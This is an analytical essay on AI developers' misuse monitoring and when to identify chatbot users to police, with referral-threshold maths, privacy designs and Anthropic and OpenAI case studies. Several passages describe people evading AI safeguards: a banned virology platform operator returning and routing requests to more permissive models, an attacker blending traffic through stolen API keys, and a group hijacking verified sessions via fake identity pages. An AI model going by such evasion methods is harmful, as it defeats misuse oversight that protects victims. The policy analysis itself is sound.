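The business systems work partly because somebody other than the user can investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that customers now have to find staff to deal with the alerts. A person with a private account has no security department, and if that person is planning an attack, an alert sent only to the customer would reach only the attacker. Encrypted messaging partly solves this problem because somebody who receives a threat on WhatsApp can report it and send the company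 a copy, but a conversation with a chatbot has no other person who could report it.

Users of these systems have to trust the chip's maker and the people who check the software. Antipov (2026), in *Никакой магии, чистый хардварный параноический кайф*, cautions that Brave can't yet offer an absolute guarantee of privacy. In October 2025 researchers published an attack, TEE.fail, that could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's sealed hardware with equipment costing less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which the company running it has. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, argue that such hardware hasn't settled the conflict between encrypted messaging and AI.

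A software update is again the easiest way to loosen the condition. Cohere plans to publish its code so that outside auditors can check that it doesn't record or leak data. Auditors could then spot a new logging function, but a classifier is harder to audit. A developer has good reason to keep its classifier secret, because misusers could otherwise practise getting past it. But outsiders can't easily tell what a secret classifier looks for, an objection Abelson and colleagues also made to secret lists of abuse images.

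In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an OpenAI engineer who works on these systems, lists software updates and appeals among the unsolved problems. A developer that bans someone because of an alert can't check whether the alert was right. OpenAI lets business customers share the relevant chats if they want to appeal. This lets innocent users clear themselves, but only by giving up the privacy they were promised.

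### Dividing the work inside a company

A developer can also divide the work between two teams, which requires no special cryptography and lets people judge when a user should be identified. One team reads flagged chats under case numbers but can't look up accounts, while the other holds the names but can't read chats. If a reviewer thinks a case meets the referral threshold and a second reviewer agrees, the identity team sends the name straight to the police without telling the review team.

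In this arrangement, one message can be enough cause to identify a user. The reviewer could read the warehouse man's four messages together without knowing who he was, and ask for his name on Thursday night. The separation of messages from identities fails when people type their own names or describe their lives in detail, so the company would need software to hide such details from the reviewers. That software would make mistakes, and might hide the detail that showed which warehouse the man meant.

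Companies already use parts of this approach. Google disconnects chats from accounts before outside reviewers see them, and Microsoft's reviewers need a manager's approval. Staff with wider access can abuse it. According to US prosecutors, a Twitter engineer looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts in 2015 on behalf of Saudi Arabia, whose government was hunting its critics. Abelson and colleagues cite Edward Snowden and Nick Leeson, the trader who ruined Barings Bank. Both got past the rules because their employers trusted them.

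A second reviewer might also prevent many mistakes. In the earlier example, reviewers referred 81 attackers and 1,000 harmless people. If a second reviewer were just as accurate and made independent mistakes, only about 73 attackers and ten harmless people would still be referred. But two people with the same training, reading the same ambiguous chat, will often make the same mistake. If the second reviewer upheld half of the mistaken referrals, 500 harmless people would still be referred.

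Approval from outside the company protects users against pressure from its managers, but it takes time. Under Britain's rules for intercepting communications, a minister can approve an urgent warrant alone, but a judge must review it within three working days. A developer could similarly refer a user to the police in an emergency and have an independent panel review the decision the following week. The panel couldn't undo a police visit, but it could order the company to restore an account and could publish how often the company had been wrong.

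Outside approval can become a formality. Between 1979 and 2012, the US court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance approved more than 33,000 government requests and rejected about a dozen. That count leaves out weak requests that the government changed or withdrew, so the court may have been stricter than it looks. A panel that reviews requests to identify chatbot users could publish how many were changed or withdrawn, as well as how many it approved and rejected.

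A limit on capacity might be harder to weaken. Abelson and colleagues note that the police interfaces in mobile phone networks support only a limited number of wiretaps. They add that an American wiretap cost $119,000 on average in 2020, which discourages casual use. OpenAI made a little over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, so a system that could reveal at most 500 names a quarter would cover its present needs. Nobody could use that system to identify every user who had criticised a government unless the company rebuilt it first.

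Finally, the company can log every lookup of a user's name and tell the user about it later, once that no longer endangers anybody. The user might recognise an ex-partner's snooping in a log entry that looks normal to an auditor. Users would still have to trust the company to follow its own procedure. It could quickly drop the second reviewer or merge the two teams. Outsiders can see a change to the software on a billion phones, but they would have no way to see this kind of change unless an auditor had the right to tell them.

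## Which harms justify identifying a user, and how should the line be drawn?

The case for identifying a user is strongest when that user threatens somebody or sexually abuses a child, because closing the account leaves the victim in danger. It is weaker for fraud and influence campaigns, since banning all the accounts together usually prevents most of the harm. It is weakest for users who threaten only themselves. Even with threats against others, a developer must decide how likely the danger has to be before it calls the police. A simple calculation gives a threshold of about 1%, but more realistic assumptions about the harms involved can raise it to 50% or higher.

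### Six harms compared

| Harm | Visible in aggregate? | How fast harm follows | Is a ban enough? | Who outside could help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated fraud or influence campaign | Often, because many accounts behave alike | Days to months | Often, if it covers the whole network | Other AI developers, app stores, social networks, banks |
| Cyberattack | Sometimes, but a lone attacker can look like an ordinary programmer | Hours | Not if the attacker already has access or stolen data | The organisation under attack, security companies, police |
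| Help with biological weapons | Rarely, because few people do it and it resembles medical research | Months or years | Not if the user returns or switches models | Governments, research institutions, companies that make DNA to order |
| Threat against a person | No | Hours to weeks | No | Police, the person threatened, mental health teams |
| Child sexual abuse | Rarely, though software can match known images | It may already be happening | No | NCMEC, police, child protection services |
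| Self-harm | Yes, as a total | Minutes to years | No, and it may remove a source of help | Crisis lines, doctors, family and friends |

### A dating network and a lone hacker

In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese studio had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the characters users chatted with. In two weeks, more than 4,700 AI characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy in-app coins to keep chatting. The studio hired real people, about one for every three AI characters, to make video calls so that the apps seemed genuine.

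Any one of these chats would have looked like ordinary role-play to a reviewer, because neither the payments nor the deception showed up in any single exchange. Without needing to know anyone's legal name, Anthropic banned the accounts and gave details to Apple, Google and the other AI developers whose models the studio was using.

Influence campaigns are similar. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of accounts that promoted a supposed think tank. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the think tank's website, 34 were copies of other people's work. OpenAI banned the accounts, whose posts had mostly drawn few views. Such bans don't always last. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that a Russian operation the company had exposed a year earlier had returned and was also trying other companies' AI tools. To stop a returning network,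 a developer needs to recognise its habits and equipment more than its members' names.

In spring 2026, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, news outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. According to Anthropic, the attacker tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14. One break-in yielded about 140,000 records, some of which revealed people's political opinions. The attacker also built a service that let anyone search by name for people connected to a political movement.

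This attacker used stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use Claude, for a month and mixed the requests with those of the keys' real owners. If Anthropic had given the police the name on an account, it would have named a victim. In a case like this, the most useful warning goes to the organisations under attack, which can fix the vulnerability without knowing who is exploiting it.

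The warning also has to be fast, because in one of Anthropic's other cases attackers went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a ten-day investigation in which the company banned accounts and notified victims as it found them. An investigation that long can protect later targets, but protecting the first one requires software that blocks requests as they arrive.

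Reviewers can't pick out the most dangerous attackers by their skill. Anthropic found that the least skilled attackers in its data used about 16 different techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled, because the AI supplied much of the expertise.

### A rule for calling the police

Suppose a reviewer believes there is a probability p that a threat is real. If it is real, a referral has a probability r of preventing the harm, and preventing it is worth V. If it isn't real, the referral costs C, which includes the distress to an innocent person and the wasted police time. On average, a referral does more good than harm when

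p · r · V > (1 − p) · C.

Rearranging this gives the lowest probability at which the developer should call the police:

p > C / (C + r · V).

Suppose preventing an attack does 1,000 times as much good as a false referral does harm, and one in ten referrals of real attackers stops the attack. Referring a real attacker then does, on average, 100 times as much good as a false referral does harm, so the developer should refer a user when the probability that the user is a real attacker is above 1/(1 + 100), or just under 1%. At that threshold, about 99 in 100 reports would turn out to be false.

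In the earlier worked example, about 7% of the people whom reviewers referred were attackers, well above this line. Fewer than 0.1% of the users flagged before human review were attackers. The rule therefore supports referrals after human review but not sending flags straight to the police.

It also suggests that OpenAI's standard may be strict, since few people would call a 1% risk "credible". If the reviewers who read the Tumbler Ridge chats in June 2025 had put the chance of an attack at 2%, the rule would have favoured calling the police.

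The answer depends heavily on V. If stopping a fraud does only ten times as much good as a false referral does harm, the line rises to 50%. If stopping a pandemic does a million times as much good, the line drops to 0.001%, and a developer would have to report almost any virologist who asked an unusual question. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The rule is a poor guide to biological risks because it can justify reporting nearly anyone when V is enormous and p is little more than a guess.

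### What raises the line

The simple rule leaves out the effect on other users. Each referral that becomes public, whether right or wrong, may discourage people from talking about their problems. If we call this cost T, the condition becomes

p · r · V > (1 − p) · C + T.

Suppose that one referral leads 100 people to keep quiet about something they needed help with, and that each silence does a tenth as much harm as a false referral. T is then 10, and the line rises from 1% to 11%. Other costs have similar effects:

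| Change to the assumptions | Lowest p that justifies a referral |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| Overloaded police stop one real attacker in 100 (r = 0.01) | 9% |
| A false referral does ten times the damage (C = 10) | 9% |
| Each referral costs 10 in lost trust (T = 10) | 11% |
| r = 0.01 and C = 10 | 50% |
| r = 0.01, C = 10 and T = 10 | No referral is worthwhile |

Nobody has measured T, and it could be negative in a clear case, because people also lose trust in a company that reads a threat, tells nobody and has to apologise after a massacre.

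Police capacity matters because an officer who looks into one report may have to put off another. If the delayed report has a 5% chance of being real, the one the officer looks into first should have at least about the same chance. A developer can't see the officer's other cases, so it depends on the police to say when its reports are delaying better ones.

The Brazilian farmer's arrest shows how little a developer may know about C. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which carries a BBC report, says that state police arrested him three days after receiving the information. They believed he meant to kill his son by the next day. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a noose in his home, and a police chief said that everything OpenAI had reported proved true. But the noose suggests a risk of suicide more clearly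 than a plan to murder a child, and nobody had charged the farmer by September.

If he was innocent and we count his 54 days in custody as 50 times worse than an ordinary mistaken visit, the line for a case like his is 33%. OpenAI could hardly have predicted this harm, because Brazilian police and judges decided how long to hold him.

C also varies between people. A visit from armed officers is more dangerous for someone who is psychotic, and may lead to deportation for someone without residence papers. *ChatGPT Adds ‘Trusted Contact’ Feature to Send Alerts When Conversations Get Dangerous* cites an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. That amounts to hundreds of thousands of people.

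Classifiers can worsen racial disparities. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that software trained to detect offensive language was up to twice as likely to flag tweets by African Americans as tweets by other people. A threat classifier with the same fault would send more harmless messages from Black users to reviewers, who might not recognise slang or song lyrics.

A developer could set a higher threshold for identifying people who have more to fear from the police, but it would first have to record their race, illness or immigration status. It would also leave some users unidentified because of who they were, even when they were as dangerous as users it identified. It would be better to reduce C for everybody, for instance by involving mental health teams.

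### Steps short of the police

The rule compares a referral with doing nothing, but a developer usually has other options. Suppose a referral to the police would stop ten of every 100 real attackers, and an easy, harmless step would stop eight of those ten. The referral would then stop only two more, which raises the line from 1% to about 5%.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to calm people down and direct them to crisis services, and Claude's consumer app displays helplines when software detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. OpenAI also alerts trusted contacts and parents, and pauses accounts whose users keep returning to violence in their chats. It developed Trusted Contact with clinicians and cites research showing that social connection protects against suicide, but it reported no trial of the feature's alerts in its launch announcement.

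The closest evidence comes from a trial led by Cheryl King at the University of Michigan. Researchers assigned 448 teenagers in hospital for suicidal thoughts or attempts to either ordinary care or ordinary care plus support from adults the teenagers had nominated. Between 11 and 14 years later, two people in the supported group had died, compared with 13 in the other group. These numbers are small, and the original trial hadn't found fewer suicide attempts in the supported group. The adults received training and weekly phone calls for three months, whereas a trusted contact gets a short notice and a link to guidance. The trial is a good reason to test such alerts, but it doesn't show that they save lives.

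Madelyn Gould and colleagues found that suicidal callers to crisis lines in the United States became less intent on dying during the call. The study had no comparison group, so some callers might have felt better anyway. It also covered people who chose to call, and a chatbot user who is shown a crisis line's number may ignore it.

Warnings may also help reduce child sexual abuse. Researchers at the University of Tasmania studied a warning and a simple chatbot that Pornhub displayed to British users who searched for abuse material. In most sessions with the warning, the user didn't search for abuse material again, and such searches declined during the trial. Some users may have gone to another site, and few contacted the helpline. In November 2026, OpenAI announced similar prompts and a tool to detect abuse images.

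Evidence on people who threaten others is much thinner. Ending a chat might interrupt a violent fantasy, or it might anger someone the chatbot was persuading to wait until morning. OpenAI could test this in less serious cases by randomly choosing between ending the chat and continuing with a calmer reply, then comparing what users write afterwards. It shouldn't experiment on the man in the warehouse example. By Thursday he has named his victims and a deadline, so OpenAI should call the police as well as show him a helpline number.

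### Checking identity before giving access

A developer can check people's identities before giving them access to some dangerous abilities. OpenAI does this for advanced cybersecurity work through its Daybreak programme. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members must pass a check of their government identity documents. Since September 2026, they have also had to log in with a physical security key or return to ordinary access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* requires organisations to give details of their professional use and acknowledges that the checks won't prevent all misuse.

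This limits identification to people who ask for extra capabilities, so people who use ChatGPT for recipes or relationship advice can keep pseudonymous accounts. But it burdens honest researchers, especially those who have no passport or employer, or who live in a country the company doesn't serve.

The case for such checks is particularly strong in biology, where intent is hard to judge from a question. In May 2026 Anthropic's software blocked requests for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, better at spreading and evading the immune system. Such work could contribute to a vaccine or a weapon. The requests came through a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude.

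Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator returned within days and began sending sensitive questions to more permissive models. From this and four other cases, Anthropic concluded that the most advanced biological capabilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users.

But the people in these cases were working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that they intended harm. Many would presumably pass a passport check. To be useful, the programme would also have to look at where they work and what they plan to do. Somebody would then have to decide which laboratories to trust.

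Criminals can also get around identity checks. One group in Anthropic's case studies lured people to fake verification pages that passed everything on to the real service. The victims completed a real identity check, and the group then took over the verified session. A physical security key makes it harder to steal a session at login, but it wouldn't stop someone who steals an API key, as the French-speaking attacker did.

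Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models in the period it studied, which is mildly encouraging. But some misuse may have gone unnoticed, and because those models have stronger filters as well as restricted access, we can't tell how much restricting access contributed.

### What outsiders would need to see

Outsiders can't check whether a developer has drawn the line sensibly unless they know where it is and what happens to people on either side. Five kinds of information would help:

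| What the developer provides | What outsiders could judge |
|---|---|
| Referral criteria, with invented cases just above and below the line | Whether the standard is reasonable |
| Numbers of people flagged, reviewed, banned and referred, by harm and country | Where cases drop out, and who is affected |
| What the police found, in fixed categories | Whether reviewers overestimate the danger |
| An independent audit of referred and dismissed cases | Whether reviewers apply the criteria consistently |
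| Numbers of notices sent, appeals made and appeals upheld | Whether innocent people can clear themselves |

A company could publish its referral criteria and keep the details of its classifiers secret, because knowing that a weapon and a named target lead to a referral doesn't reveal which words trigger a flag. Canada's Bill C-34 would require companies to disclose some of this information.

The figures should count people as well as reports, because OpenAI may send NCMEC several reports about the same user or image, and its totals include follow-up reports. A rise in the total could therefore mean more offenders or only more reports about the same ones. OpenAI's transparency page gives no totals for flags, human reviews or the company's own referrals to the police.

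Police could tell the developer how each referral turned out without revealing anyone's identity. They might report that they couldn't find the person, found no danger, found someone who needed help, or found a weapon or a plan. If reviewers had given each of 200 referrals a 5% chance of being a real threat, police should find serious evidence in about ten. If they found it in only one, the reviewers would probably be overestimating the risk. Companies may have to pool their results, because one company's cases in a single country could be too few to show a pattern.

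Dismissed cases need a different kind of audit. In the worked example, reviewers dismissed nine attackers and about 99,000 harmless people. An auditor who read 1,000 of those cases at random would have less than a one-in-ten chance of finding even one attacker, and would invade many people's privacy. It would be more efficient to add realistic invented threats to the reviewers' queue and measure how many they catch. The auditor could then read only the real cases that reviewers had found hardest to decide.

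A developer should also tell users about a referral once the police agree that doing so is safe, or after a fixed period unless a judge extends that period. OpenAI lets people appeal bans but reviews the appeals itself. An outside panel could hear the most serious appeals, such as those from people the police have cleared. Appealing shouldn't require users to give up more privacy than necessary, but it sometimes does. Constantin reports that adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for teenagers can correct the error through Persona, an age-checking company.

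### Would dangerous users run their own models?

Strict monitoring could drive dangerous users to models that run on their own computers, where no developer can flag them. Some have already built systems that run without Claude. Anthropic describes a consultant who used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, designed to cover about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system used AI models on local machines, so Anthropic's ban ended Claude's help with the engineering but did not stop the surveillance. A group in Yemen that had used Claude to write missile guidance software also built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude.

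Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often people switch. They also don't show that monitoring caused the switch, since an intelligence service has good reasons to keep its data on its own machines anyway.

Other cases suggest that many users would rather not leave. The operator of the virology platform had other models available but went to considerable trouble to get back to Claude. Another researcher, who was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals, used two weak models for weeks because filters blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger ones. Anthropic judged that the weak models provided mostly clerical help. Pushing a user towards a weaker model is therefore useful when the harm depends on expert assistance.

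The gain is much smaller for a planned shooting, which requires little expertise. If the man in the warehouse example ran a model at home, it would help him almost as much, and the managers would have no chance of a warning. The objection is therefore strongest for threats against people, where identifying the user is also most valuable.

Suppose 100 people planning attacks use a chatbot. Under moderate monitoring they all stay, and the developer catches 60. Under strict monitoring it catches 90% of those who stay, so if more than a third leave, it catches fewer attackers and exposes more innocent people. Monitoring that drives away a few attackers still catches more than no monitoring, but making it stricter can eventually mean the developer catches fewer.

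No developer has published an estimate of how many dangerous users leave. Investigators could gather some evidence by recording which AI tools people used before serious attacks, including models on their own computers. Some of the best safeguards work whichever model a person uses. A company that makes DNA to order can check every sequence for dangerous viruses, and a colleague who hears a threat can report it.
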